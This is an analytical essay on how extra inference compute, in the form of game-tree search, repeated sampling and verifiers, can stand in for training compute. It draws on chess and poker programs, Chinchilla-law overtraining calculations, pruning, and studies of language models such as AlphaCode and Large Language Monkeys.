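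Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer on 15.3 billion moves that Stockfish had rated by searching for 50 milliseconds each, which would take one machine 8,864 days. This moved the search from play into training, where it has to be done only once. The transformer still played about 400 points below Stockfish at that time limit. Making the network 15 times larger had added 234 points, and doubling it again added only 40.

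Second, by a rough count, the transformer without search uses about as much compute per move as AlphaZero with search, and its tournament rating is 171 points lower. The transformer evaluates every legal move separately, about 30 in a typical position, and reads 79 tokens each time. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, this comes to about 1.3 × 10¹² FLOP per move. AlphaZero's network has 27.6 million parameters and applies most of them at each of the 64 squares, so 400 rounds of search take about 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP.

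Leela's newer networks are better evidence that training can replace search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes one of them, BT4, as playing at grandmaster level from its move probabilities alone, which takes a single run of the network. In the paper's own small match, BT4 won all five games against one human rated above 2,100, and it also solved thousands of checkmate puzzles. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) explains that BT4's developers aimed for playing strength from the start. Ruoss and colleagues instead wanted to see how well a network could imitate a chess engine that uses search.

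The strongest programs still search. In April 2026, the Computer Chess Rating Lists had Stockfish at 3,652 and Leela with search at 3,444.

### Poker and the factor of 100,000

In 2015 the poker program Claudico lost to four professionals over 80,000 hands. It had trained for about two months on a thousand processors, but it acted instantly during play, while the humans stopped to think about hard decisions. Noam Brown, who worked on Claudico at Carnegie Mellon University and later on reasoning models at OpenAI, told the podcast No Priors that he then calculated the benefit of adding search. He found it was equivalent to scaling up the model "by a hundred thousand x". In three years of work on larger models, he had scaled them up by a factor of about 100.

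The "model" was a set of poker strategies rather than a neural network. Poker has too many possible hands for a program to work out a strategy for each, so the team grouped similar hands into buckets and computed one strategy per bucket. Brown likens the number of buckets to the number of parameters in a neural network.

Search also works differently in poker. A chess program can analyse the current position in isolation, but a poker player's best action depends on what the opponent might hold and what the opponent could have gained by playing differently earlier. A poker program therefore computes a rough strategy for the whole game in advance. During a hand, it computes a finer strategy for the rest of the hand, using the rough one to estimate what the opponent could have gained from those earlier alternatives.

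Brown (2026), in *RL for LLMs*, a set of lecture slides, shows a chart of scaling in "a medium-sized poker game" and credits it to Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*. They measured exploitability, the amount that a perfect opponent would win from the program, in thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory bet) per hand. Lower is better. These are their results for a simplified game that ends after the fourth shared card, with the best of their search methods:

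| Buckets | Without search | With search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 684.6 | 113.3 |
| 2,000 | 465.1 | 83.2 |
| 20,000 | 345.5 | 70.7 |

The measurements cover a hundredfold increase in buckets, which only halved the exploitability. Search with 200 buckets did far better than 20,000 buckets without it, so in this game search is certainly equivalent to more than a 100-fold increase in buckets. Larger estimates are extrapolated. If exploitability keeps falling by the same proportion with each tenfold increase, matching search's exploitability of 113.3 without search would take about 180,000 times the original 200 buckets, which is presumably where the factor of 100,000 comes from. Extrapolating from only the first step in the table gives a factor of 45,000, and using only the second gives 560,000.

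The highest of these estimates is impossible. This game has about 55 million distinct situations for each sequence of bets, or 276,000 times 200. With a bucket for every situation, grouping would cause no error and exploitability would fall almost to zero. The straight line must therefore bend downwards before that point, and the true factor is probably smaller than a straight line would give.

In two versions of an even shorter game, Brown and Sandholm tested enough buckets to match search without using it. In the smaller version, exploitability was 9.6 with search and 200 buckets, and 9.1 with 30,000 buckets and no search, so search was equivalent to slightly less than a 150-fold increase in buckets. In the larger version, it was equivalent to about a 100-fold increase, interpolating between the measured points. Adding buckets helped much more in these games, so fewer extra buckets were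 needed to match search.

These factors are closer to compute-equivalent gains than to exchange rates, because they leave out the compute that the search uses. They also rely on the number of buckets as a proxy for training compute. Search clearly helped a great deal in poker, but the "100,000 times" figure comes from extrapolating a trend line for one simplified game.

### From games to language

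We can't assume that a rate measured in Hex applies to language tasks. Even in Hex, the rate falls from 1.6 to 0.7 as players improve. In poker, the value of search differs between two simplified games by a factor of several hundred or more, if the extrapolation is even roughly right.

Board games also suit search because their rules determine exactly which position follows each move and who has won at the end. A search can therefore look ahead without making mistakes about the resulting positions, and training gets a correct result for every game without extra work. Most writing tasks have no comparable rules, so search over written reasoning has to rely on a model to propose the steps and usually on another to judge them, and errors by either can misdirect the search. Proofs and programs that a computer can check are closer to games in this respect.

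Some tasks also depend on information that search can't produce. A chess position contains everything needed to find the best move, given enough time, but a language model that never learned the year of a treaty can't find it by exploring more lines of reasoning. Villalobos and Atkinson therefore expect tree search to help mainly with tasks that consist of a sequence of steps.

Jones's explanation, however, suggests a better rate in language than in Hex. If search is efficient because it works on one case while training has to cover all of them, its advantage should be larger in language, where the range of possible cases is much wider. This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that search is as reliable in language as in a game. The Hex results can't show whether the wider range of cases would outweigh a loss of reliability.

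Chess is a more direct test because the task stays the same while the inference technique changes. Tree search makes chess programs far stronger than any human. Language models that reason about their moves in words had gained much less by April 2026, when *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reported no known case of one reaching competition level this way. The gain from inference evidently depends on the technique as well as the task.

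Brown did not treat the poker figure as a measurement for language. In Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023), he described the search methods for poker and Go as "relatively domain specific" and said that a truly general way to use extra inference was still missing. The notes to a later interview, Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, equate one unit of inference compute with 1,000 to 10,000 times more model size, but add that such reasoning became possible only after GPT-4. If so, the exchange rate in language depends on how good the underlying model already is, and a weak model may have no useful rate at all. Among Jones's Hex players, by contrast, even quite small networks gained from a larger search.

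## Overtraining and pruning

Overtraining and pruning use extra training to get the same performance from a smaller model. This is the reverse of search in game programs, where the program runs its network many times to make up for limited training.

### The cost of a smaller model

The Chinchilla law is enough to work out what overtraining costs. With letters in place of the fitted exponents, it is

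L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data. A/N^a is the extra loss from having too few parameters (the "size term"), and B/D^b is the extra loss from having too little data (the "data term").

Let IC be inference compute per token and TC be training compute. Since IC = 2N and TC = 6ND, it follows that N = IC/2 and D = TC/(3 × IC). Villalobos and Atkinson substitute these into the law:

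L = E + A(IC/2)^−a + B(TC/(3 × IC))^−b

Lowering IC raises the size term. To keep the loss the same, the developer has to raise TC until the data term has fallen by an equal amount. The cost of making a compute-optimal model s times smaller then follows in four steps:

1. At the compute-optimal point, a times the size term equals b times the data term. Otherwise the developer could lower the loss by changing the size and using the same compute.
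2. Dividing N by s multiplies the size term by s^a.
3. The data term has to absorb this increase, which leaves a fraction 1 − (b/a)(s^a − 1) of it.
4. The amount of data therefore grows by that fraction to the power −1/b. Training compute grows by the same factor divided by s, because each token now passes through a smaller model.

The trade-off does not depend on E, A or B. It is also the same for every compute budget, as de Vries points out in *Go smol or go home*.

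Suppose a developer makes the model five times smaller, which cuts inference compute per token by 0.7 OOM. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced the law, estimated a at 0.3392 and b at 0.2849. With these values, the size term grows by 73%. To keep the loss the same, the data term has to shrink by 61%, which takes 27 times as much data. Training compute therefore rises by a factor of 27/5, or about 5.4. This is an increase of 0.74 OOM, close to the 0.7 OOM saved per token at inference.

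These constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered data from 240 of the original training runs using a published chart, then refitted the law and got 0.3478 for a and 0.3658 for b. The original team had averaged the errors over its runs instead of summing them, which made the fitting program stop too early, as one of its lead authors confirmed. The published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla, which the same team had trained on 20. The corrected constants imply about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also supports the original advice on how to split a training budget.

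With the corrected constants, a fivefold cut in model size requires 70 times as much data and 14 times as much training compute, or 1.15 orders of magnitude. The table gives the same calculation for other sizes.

| Model made smaller by a factor of | Training compute, published constants | Training compute, corrected constants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 3 | 1.8 times | 2.1 times |
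| 4 | 2.9 times | 4.5 times |
| 5 | 5.4 times | 14 times |
| 6 | 12 times | 120 times |
| 8 | 130 times | impossible |
| 10 | 7 million times | impossible |

The impossible entries are those where the model is so small that the size term alone exceeds the original sum of the size and data terms, so even infinite data can't bring the loss back down. The limit is s^a = 1 + a/b, which gives a model 10.1 times smaller with the published constants and 6.8 times smaller with the corrected ones. Under the corrected fit, no model smaller than about 11 billion parameters could match the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla if trained on the same kind of data in the same way. Better data or training methods would change the constants, so a small recent model can beat Chinchilla without contradicting the law.

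Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that overtraining trades 1.2 OOM of training compute for 0.7 OOM of inference compute. They use the published constants, but their estimate looks much worse than 0.74 for 0.7 because it starts from a smaller model. Their 6-to-1 limits leave out the first 0.1 OOM of shrinkage below the optimal size, which needs only 2% more training compute, and include the stretch from 0.7 to 0.8 OOM below it, which needs nearly half an OOM more. With the corrected constants, the same limits give 1.0 OOM of training for 0.6 OOM of inference.

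They also say, more loosely, that 2 OOM of extra training saves 1 OOM of inference. Starting from the formula's optimum, 2 OOM of extra training allows a model 8 times smaller with the published constants and 6 times smaller with the corrected ones. The claim is acceptable as a round number, but anyone aiming for a full factor of ten would run into the floor on model size.

A model can also be larger than the compute-optimal size. According to calculations on the blog Educating Silicon, a model twice that size needs 15% more training compute to reach the same loss, and twice as much compute per answer. But it needs only 57% as much training data, which might suit a field such as robotics, where data is scarce.

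### How firm the floor is

De Vries did not expect developers to reach the formula's floor. He put the "critical model size" at about 30% of the optimal size, where the published constants imply roughly twice the training compute. He described it as a region of diminishing returns rather than a sharp threshold, and warned that nobody had fitted the law to small models trained for a very long time.

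Sardana, Portes and colleagues ran that experiment in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024). They trained 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, though they reached 10,000 only with the smallest model and stopped at 1,000 or earlier with the others. The loss kept falling throughout, so they found no evidence for a critical size.

This result is consistent with the floor, because the Chinchilla law also predicts that the loss keeps falling as training data is added. At 10,000 tokens per parameter, 500 times the usual ratio, the corrected constants put the data term at about a tenth of its value at the usual ratio, so more data can still lower the loss. The floor limits which larger models a small model can match, even if the small model keeps improving forever.

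Sardana and colleagues' data are more informative about where the floor lies. When they fitted the law to all 47 runs, a was 0.18 and b was 0.24. With these exponents, the derivation above puts the floor at about 22 times smaller, and a fivefold cut in model size takes only 2.4 times the training compute. When they used only runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, the exponents were 0.08 and 0.13, which would put the floor at about 400 times smaller. They conclude that fits to ordinary training runs overestimate the value of extra data, so such fits can make extreme overtraining look far better than it is. None of their curves matched the longest runs of the 150-million-parameter model well.

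*Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) traces such errors to the form of the law, which treats size and data as if they did not interact. In a set of about 400 training runs, the Chinchilla law's predictions were off by 2% on average for runs with more data than those used to fit it. The corrected constants put Chinchilla's loss at 1.97, of which only 0.16 comes from the size and data terms, so a 2% error equals about a quarter of the loss that a developer could still remove with a larger model or more data.

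Their remedy is to raise the sum of the two terms to a power, fitted to the data, before adding E. This cut the error to 0.9%. Under the new law, two models with equal sums still have equal loss, so the derivation above still works and there is still a floor, whose position is determined by the new exponents.

Limited capacity may put a floor on model size. Ruiloba Portilla cites Huang and colleagues, who found that below a certain size, a model can't learn rare and complex tasks even with unlimited data, because common tasks use up its capacity.

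The floor is therefore uncertain by a factor of about three, but moderate overtraining takes little extra compute under any of these fits. Making a model three times smaller takes 1.4 times the training compute under the fit to all of Sardana and colleagues' runs, 1.8 times under Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, and 2.1 times under the corrected constants.

### When it pays

To decide how far to overtrain, Sardana and colleagues look for the model that minimises 6 × N × (training tokens) + 2 × N × (lifetime inference tokens) at a given loss. If a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model and expects 2 trillion tokens of use, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on more data saves 17% of the total. For the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion tokens of use, the best choice has 13.6 billion parameters and 2.84 times the training data, and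 saves 28%. When lifetime use is far below the number of training tokens, the compute-optimal model is already close to the best choice. (These examples use the published constants, so they are slightly too favourable to small models.)

Overtraining can reduce cost by a much larger percentage than it reduces FLOP, because a chip typically achieves 40–60% of its peak speed in training but can drop to about 1% when it generates tokens one at a time. Among models that match the quality of a 70-billion-parameter model and process 2 trillion tokens after training, Sardana and colleagues find that the compute-optimal model uses only 1.3% more total FLOP than the model that minimizes FLOP across training and use, but costs 36% more than the cheapest model. It may therefore make sense for a developer to overtrain well beyond the point that minimizes total FLOP.

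### Pruning

In the version of pruning that Villalobos and Atkinson studied, the developer resets the remaining weights to their initial values before each round of retraining.

Each round trains a smaller network than the one before. If a developer removes a fraction x of the weights each time, the rounds take 1, (1 − x), (1 − x)² and so on times the compute of the original training. The total after n rounds is

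(1 − (1 − x)^n)/x

times the original. Removing 20% each time leaves about 10% of the weights after ten rounds, and the total is (1 − 0.1)/0.2, or 4.5 times the original training compute. Further rounds add very little, since the total can never exceed 1/x, which here is 5. Pruning therefore has to stop because performance drops, while the compute it takes hardly matters.

Villalobos and Atkinson found that the largest networks in their data could be pruned to about 10% of their weights without losing performance. That saves 1 OOM of inference for roughly 0.7 OOM of training, although their summary table says about 1 OOM of training. By either figure, pruning would take less extra training than overtraining does for so large a cut in inference. But they doubt that the result would hold on harder tasks or in language models. The networks classified images, and larger ones could lose a larger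 share of their weights. Villalobos and Atkinson attribute this to overfitting, because the networks had more parameters than the data warranted and could do without many of them.

### Small models that try many times

Another use for a small model is to run it more often. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, by Nicholas Roberts and colleagues at Wisconsin and Stanford, examines how to train a model when the user will draw k answers to each problem and count it as solved if any of them is right. They call the resulting formulas Train-to-Test scaling laws. The simpler of the two adds a term to the Chinchilla law:

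L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b + G/k^g

L is now a loss on the task, based on the chance that at least one answer is right, and G and g are further constants. The training budget limits 6ND and the inference budget limits 2Nk, so halving the model's size doubles both the data it can be trained on and the number of tries it gets. The best model size is therefore smaller than under the ordinary law, where shrinking the model at a fixed training budget only allows more data.

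The second formula predicts the success rate directly, so it has to account for some problems being harder than others. If a model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, its average success rate is 50%, but extra tries don't help. The optimal ratio under both formulas is far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

Roberts and colleagues fitted the formulas to 106 models with between 5 million and 901 million parameters, including 21 that they overtrained for the purpose. They compared the best overtrained model with the best model from ordinary scaling, using the same training budget (2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP) and the same inference budget (2 × 10⁹ FLOP for each token of the answer) for both. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, an overtrained model with 37 million parameters scored 49.9% and an ordinary one with 455 million scored 27.3%. These budgets allow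 about 3,100 training tokens per parameter and 27 tries for the small model, and about 20 tokens per parameter and 2 tries for the large one.

The overtrained model won on all eight tasks, but some of these wins mean little. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, it scored 0.14% and the larger model scored 0.07%. On five tasks the larger model had 901 million parameters, so it got only one try and, by the same arithmetic, only about five training tokens per parameter. LAMBADA is a fairer comparison because the larger model had a normal amount of training data.

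Overtrained models kept their advantage after fine-tuning (further training on the task itself), though it was sometimes smaller. After fine-tuning on the answers alone, an overtrained model scored 66.8% on SciQ, a set of science questions, and an ordinary model scored 57.6%. Roberts and colleagues note earlier evidence that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune.

All of these models are tiny by current standards. The forecasts for training budgets of 10²⁵ FLOP extend the formulas more than 5 orders of magnitude beyond the largest run, and even over a short range, both formulas somewhat overestimated the overtrained models' performance. The scoring also favours the small model, because someone who needs one word and gets 27 guesses still has to pick the right one. The result therefore applies in practice only where checking an answer is easy and reliable.

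Still, the results affect which baseline is fair. If a user plans to draw many samples, a compute-optimal model is the wrong starting point, and comparisons that use one may understate what a given amount of training and inference compute can achieve.

### Current models are already overtrained

Villalobos and Atkinson's view is that overtraining can save only inference compute, but they assume that models already use as little training compute as possible for their performance. This assumption was reasonable for GPT-3, PaLM and Chinchilla, but is no longer true of most models.

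According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the number of training tokens per active parameter in models with public weights grew 3.1-fold a year from 2022 to 2025, reaching about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio in recent models. Meta's Llama 2-70B had 29 tokens per parameter in July 2023, and nine months later Llama 3-70B had 214. Ruiloba Portilla finds that model size relative to the compute-optimal size has halved about every 15 months.

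The next table places several models on the trade-off curve. The token counts come from Epoch AI's data table *training tokens per parameter*, a researcher's *synthetic pretraining tracker* (2026), and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The last two columns compare each model with a compute-optimal one that has the same loss, using the corrected constants and taking 20 tokens per parameter as optimal.

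| Model | Training tokens per active parameter | Times smaller | Times more training compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinchilla | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3-70B | 214 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 670 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2,460 | 4.4 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,500 | 4.8 | 10 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 60,000 | 5.9 | about 90 |

The blog Educating Silicon gets higher figures for Llama 3-70B, estimating that the model is 3.7 times smaller for 3 times the training compute. But it treats the increase in tokens per parameter as the increase in total tokens, and tokens per parameter rise faster because the model also gets smaller.

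The entries for the DeepSeek models are less certain than the others because these models are mixtures of experts, and the law describes models that use all their parameters on every token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. It was trained on only about 21 tokens per total parameter, almost exactly the Chinchilla ratio. Inactive parameters can store knowledge without adding to the compute per token, so the model is probably less overtrained than the table suggests.

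Overtraining further would save little more inference compute. A model at 20 times the Chinchilla ratio is already about a third of the compute-optimal size. Taking it to the 6-to-1 limit would shrink it only by another factor of about 1.6 and would take 4.6 times as much training compute. Qwen3-8B is already at that limit, and Qwen3-0.6B is far past it. The need to run on a phone may justify going that far, but trading training compute for inference compute does not justify it alone.

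Developers can now save training compute by going back towards larger models trained on fewer tokens. By the corrected constants, a model with 38 billion parameters and 760 billion training tokens would have the same loss as Qwen3-8B, but training it would take 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP instead of 1.7 × 10²⁴. Each token would take 4.8 times as much inference compute, so the developer would save 1 OOM of training compute by using about 0.7 OOM more inference compute. For search in Hex, Jones measured 1.2 OOM of inference per OOM of training saved. This matters for limits on training compute because a developer under such a limit can do without overtraining.

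This saving ends at the compute-optimal size. It also requires a new training run, whereas a user can add search or repeated sampling to a finished model. Models with equal loss can still differ in some abilities. Sardana and colleagues found that loss closely predicted average benchmark scores, but factual knowledge seems to depend more on size. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that Flash does worse than Pro on factual knowledge because it is smaller, but comes close on reasoning when it can think for longer.

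The 6ND formula can also understate the compute needed to produce a small model. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, estimated from prices and response speeds that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters, compared with 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. He attributed the change partly to overtraining, but also to distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, and to training on text written by other models. The small model's 6ND leaves out the compute used to train or run those other models. A developer that has to train the large model anyway may need little extra compute for the small one, but a developer starting from nothing would need more than the small model's 6ND.

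## Repeated sampling and tree search in language models

A small model can make up for limited training by answering the same question many times. The amount of training compute this replaces depends on how often a single answer is right and on how reliably someone can pick out the right answers.

### How success grows with the number of samples

Suppose a model has a probability p of solving a problem on one try, and each try is independent of the others. All k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

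pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The table gives this for single problems with p = 1% and p = 0.01%, and for an invented benchmark of five problems with p = 10%, 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001%.

| Samples (k) | p = 1% | p = 0.01% | Average over the five problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% | 2% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.1% | 15% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% | 35% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 10% | 55% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 63% | 75% |

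The chance of solving a single problem rises fairly suddenly as samples are added. With p = 1%, it rises from 10% at 10 samples to 95% at 300. With p = 0.01%, the same rise occurs between 1,000 and 30,000 samples. The benchmark score rises slowly and steadily. Beyond ten samples, each tenfold increase adds about 20 percentage points, because roughly one more problem becomes likely to be solved.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out when this happens. On each problem, the negative logarithm of pass@k shrinks exponentially as k grows. The negative logarithm of the average pass@k across problems shrinks more slowly, as the power law k^−b, if the benchmark has enough problems with a tiny single-sample success rate p. For this to happen, the number of problems with a given p has to vary as p^(b−1) when p is close to zero.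 Once most problems are solved, b = 0.3 means that ten times as many samples halve the unsolved share. They confirmed both patterns with the Pythia family of small language models on 128 competition problems from MATH.

The formula also shows that the exchange rate depends on how much p falls when training compute is cut. As long as kp is well below 1, pass@k is roughly kp. If cutting training compute to a tenth also cuts p to a tenth, ten times as many samples keep pass@k about the same. If both models are compute-optimal, the smaller one needs only about a third as much compute per sample, so total inference compute rises about threefold, for an exchange rate of 0.5. If p instead falls to a hundredth, the rate is 1.5.

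A very small per-sample success rate p is difficult to measure. Researchers usually draw N samples, count the C correct ones, and calculate pass@k, the chance that k samples picked at random from the N include at least one correct answer. One correct answer in 10,000 gives a pass@100 of 1%. No correct answers in 10,000 could mean that p is one in 100,000 or that the model will never solve the problem. A million samples would almost certainly include a correct answer in the first case but would include none in the second.

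### Why selection sets a limit

Using pass@k assumes that someone can check all k answers. Programming contest entrants can submit only a few programs, so researchers also use n@k, the chance that when a filter picks n answers from k samples, at least one of the n is correct.

Suppose the filter lets through a share t of the correct answers and a share f of the wrong ones. The proportion of correct answers among those that get through is

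q = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The number of samples does not appear in this formula. If p is 0.01% and the filter passes every correct program and one in a thousand wrong ones, then q is about 9%, and ten submissions chosen at random from those that pass have a 61% chance of including a correct one. It takes about 9,000 samples to get ten programs through the filter, and drawing a million instead would leave the chance at 61%.

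Only a better filter or a better model can raise that limit. Davidson and colleagues estimated that AlphaCode's methods for choosing which programs to submit improved performance about as much as using six times the training compute would, while less than doubling inference compute.

### The AlphaCode fits

Villalobos and Atkinson based their estimates for Epoch AI on AlphaCode's published results for models of several sizes. With ten submissions per problem, success followed an S-shaped curve as inference compute grew, and larger models levelled off at a higher score. A smaller model could therefore match a larger one only over a limited range. In their fit, using 1.45 orders of magnitude (OOM) more inference compute saves 1 OOM of training compute. This tradeoff was about the same at every scale, but the data cover too few OOM to be very confident that it is constant.

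For unlimited submissions, they used an S-curve that always ends at 100%. Its slope b grows with the logarithm of training compute, which they attribute to larger models exploring possible solutions better. Along the steep part of the curve, accuracy is b times the number of orders of magnitude by which inference compute exceeds some starting point.

This formula implies that each further saving of training compute takes more inference compute than the last. A model with a slope of b = 0.15 (an invented value) needs 4 OOM of inference compute beyond the starting point to reach 60% accuracy. If less training reduces b to 0.10, the model needs 2 OOM more, for a total of 6. An equal further cut, to 0.05, adds another 6 OOM, for a total of 12.

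According to the fit, 3–4 orders of magnitude (OOM) more inference compute can replace up to 2 OOM of training compute at small scales, and 6 OOM more can replace 4 OOM close to perfect accuracy. These are the largest reductions in training compute Villalobos and Atkinson found for any technique, but they got the second estimate by extending the curve over twice the range of the data.

The extension may not hold. In Villalobos and Atkinson's other dataset, the performance of Minerva, Google's mathematics model, levelled off on MATH as samples increased, even when any number of answers was allowed. They thought AlphaCode might do the same with enough samples. If so, the formula for unlimited submissions would be wrong, and the one for limited submissions, which gives a saving of about 1 OOM, would apply instead.

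The report also gives different figures for this result. Its opening list gives a saving of 3–4 OOM of training for 5–6 OOM of inference, a later passage gives 3 for 6, and the detailed analysis gives 4 for 6. These figures imply that each OOM of training saved requires 1.25 to 2 OOM of inference. That range is small compared with the doubt about whether the curve continues at all. Villalobos and Atkinson expected few economically important tasks to have solutions this easy to check, and named hacking and chip design as possible exceptions.

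### Ten thousand samples

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested repeated sampling on a much wider set of models. They drew up to 10,000 answers per problem on school and competition mathematics, formal proofs and contest programming, and up to 250 per problem on fixing real software bugs. They measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, which equals pass@k averaged over the problems.

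Coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one sample, kept rising with more samples on nearly every task. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, passing the 43% that the best system at the time scored with one attempt. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, went from 0.02% to 7.1% on contest programming. But every Pythia model scored zero on those contest problems even with 10,000 samples, perhaps because the Pythia training data contained less code. Repeated sampling can't replace training on problems where a model's chance of success per sample is zero or negligible.

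Brown and colleagues' comparison of two Llama 3 models can be used to estimate a saving in training compute, though they don't state one. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions on about the same amount of text, so the larger one took about nine times as much training compute. With the same inference budget, the smaller model had higher coverage on both sets of word problems and on the formal proofs. For these tasks, a developer could save 0.9 OOM of training compute without using more inference compute. On contest programming, the larger model was almost always better at the same budget, so any saving in training compute would require more inference compute.

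Within a family of models, coverage curves had about the same slope and differed mainly in how many samples they needed before coverage began to rise. That conflicts with the AlphaCode fit, where larger models have steeper curves. If the slopes are equal, a small model needs the same multiple of the large model's samples at every target score, whereas in the AlphaCode formula the multiple grows with the target. Brown and colleagues judged the slopes similar by overlaying the curves, so the evidence for equal slopes is only suggestive.

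Coverage on word problems also overstates what a user would get, because the researchers checked each sample against an answer key, which a user with a new problem doesn't have. On MATH, the smaller Llama model's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. Over the same range, the accuracy of the best of three practical methods for choosing an answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. The three methods were a majority vote, a reward model (a model that scores answers), and a combination of the two. A majority vote can't select a correct answer that appears once in a thousand samples, and the reward model did no better.

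Some correct answers may be guesses, since the answer to many mathematics problems is a small whole number. Brown and colleagues read 105 of the Llama model's correct solutions to school problems and found sound reasoning in over 90% of them. They did not check Pythia-160M's solutions in the same way, though its coverage on MATH rose from 0.27% to 57%. Guessing seems a more likely explanation for a model that weak.

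### When the verifier makes mistakes

Programs are easier to check than answers to word problems, but tests can miss bugs. To measure how much this matters, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, used two sets of simple coding tasks. They had models write programs for each task until one passed the original tests, then checked that program with much more thorough tests.

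The q formula applies here too, with a single submission. If a model writes a correct program 20% of the time and 10% of its wrong programs pass the tests, 71% of its passing programs are correct. More sampling doesn't raise that figure, so the model can't match a stronger one that is right 80% of the time on its first try. If the weak model is right only 5% of the time, the limit falls to 34%.

Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern across several families of models. Models that were weaker on a single try had a higher share of wrong programs among those that passed the tests, and many could not have matched one answer from GPT-4o even with an infinite sampling budget. In those cases, sampling can't replace any of the missing training compute. They suggest that weak models understand the tasks less well, but the arithmetic above would produce part of the effect anyway, because weak models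 write more wrong programs and the tests miss some of them. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests.

More sampling can also do harm. The researchers gave each correct program a value of 1 and each faulty program that passed the tests a penalty of between 0 and 8. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even when compute was assumed to be free. A problem that a model hasn't solved after several tries is probably hard, so the next program to pass the tests is more likely to be faulty. When the penalty was high enough, the best choice was not to use the weak model.

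Tests can also reject correct programs. Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 35 of 122 contest problems rejected some known correct solutions. This is usually less serious than accepting incorrect programs, because a model can keep sampling until a correct program passes.

*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026; first released in December 2025) analyses mathematically how the quality of the judge affects sampling. In its simplified setting, a model fitted to training examples draws k predictions of a number, and the judge favours those closest to its own estimate of the correct value.

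If the judge's estimate is exact and it always picks the closest of k sampled predictions, the average squared error falls as 1/k², because the closest prediction is roughly 1/k from the target. With a slightly inaccurate judge, every extra sample can still reduce the error, provided the judge doesn't select too strictly. With a badly inaccurate judge, the error falls at first and then rises as k grows, because a larger set of predictions is more likely to include one that fits the judge's mistake.

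Halder and Pehlevan also compared extra samples with extra training data. With an exact judge and an easy task, a given percentage increase in samples could reduce the error far more than the same increase in data, but this advantage shrank as the task became harder. The theory compares numbers of samples with numbers of training examples, so it doesn't give a saving in FLOP. In experiments on school mathematics, performance peaked at a certain number of samples when a general-purpose language model acted as judge, but improved almost steadily with a specialised verifier.

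### Comparisons with much larger models

The most direct estimates come from comparing a small model that uses extra inference with a large model that doesn't. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison on MATH, using a larger model with about 14 times as many parameters. The larger model also took about 14 times the training compute (1.15 OOM), since both models had the same amount of training data.

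They trained the small model to revise its own answers and trained a verifier, called a process reward model, to score each step of a solution. They then sorted the questions into five levels of difficulty and chose the best way to use the extra compute at each level. This matched the accuracy of picking the best of many samples while using as little as a quarter of the inference compute.

The comparison with the larger model gives both sides the same total compute for training and lifetime use. Making a model M times larger multiplies both its training compute and its inference compute by M. If the developer instead keeps the small model, the number of samples that the saving pays for is

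M + 3(M − 1)/R

where R is the number of tokens generated over the model's life, with one answer per question, divided by the number of training tokens. The factor of 3 appears because a training token takes three times as much compute as a generated one. The next table applies the formula with M = 14 to the three values of R that the team tested. Its last two columns are calculated here.

| R | Samples per question | Inference compute, relative to the larger model | Exchange rate if the two models score the same |
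| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.16 | 258 | 18 times | 1.1 |
| 0.79 | 63 | 4.5 times | 0.6 |
| 22 | 16 | 1.1 times | 0.05 |

With light use, the small model outperformed the larger one on easy and medium questions, and sometimes on questions at the second-hardest level. The exchange rate for those questions is no worse than about 1.1. With heavy use, the budget allowed only 16 samples, and the larger model was often better. No method made much progress at the hardest level, so there is no exchange rate for those questions.

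Several choices favoured the small model. Snell and colleagues enlarged the other model without training it on more data, which is not the most efficient use of training compute, and let it answer each question only once. Their formula leaves out the verifier's compute, which would roughly double the inference figure if the verifier were as large as the model. They also used the correct answers to sort the questions. Their method of sorting without the answers takes 2,048 samples per question, far more than any budget in the table.

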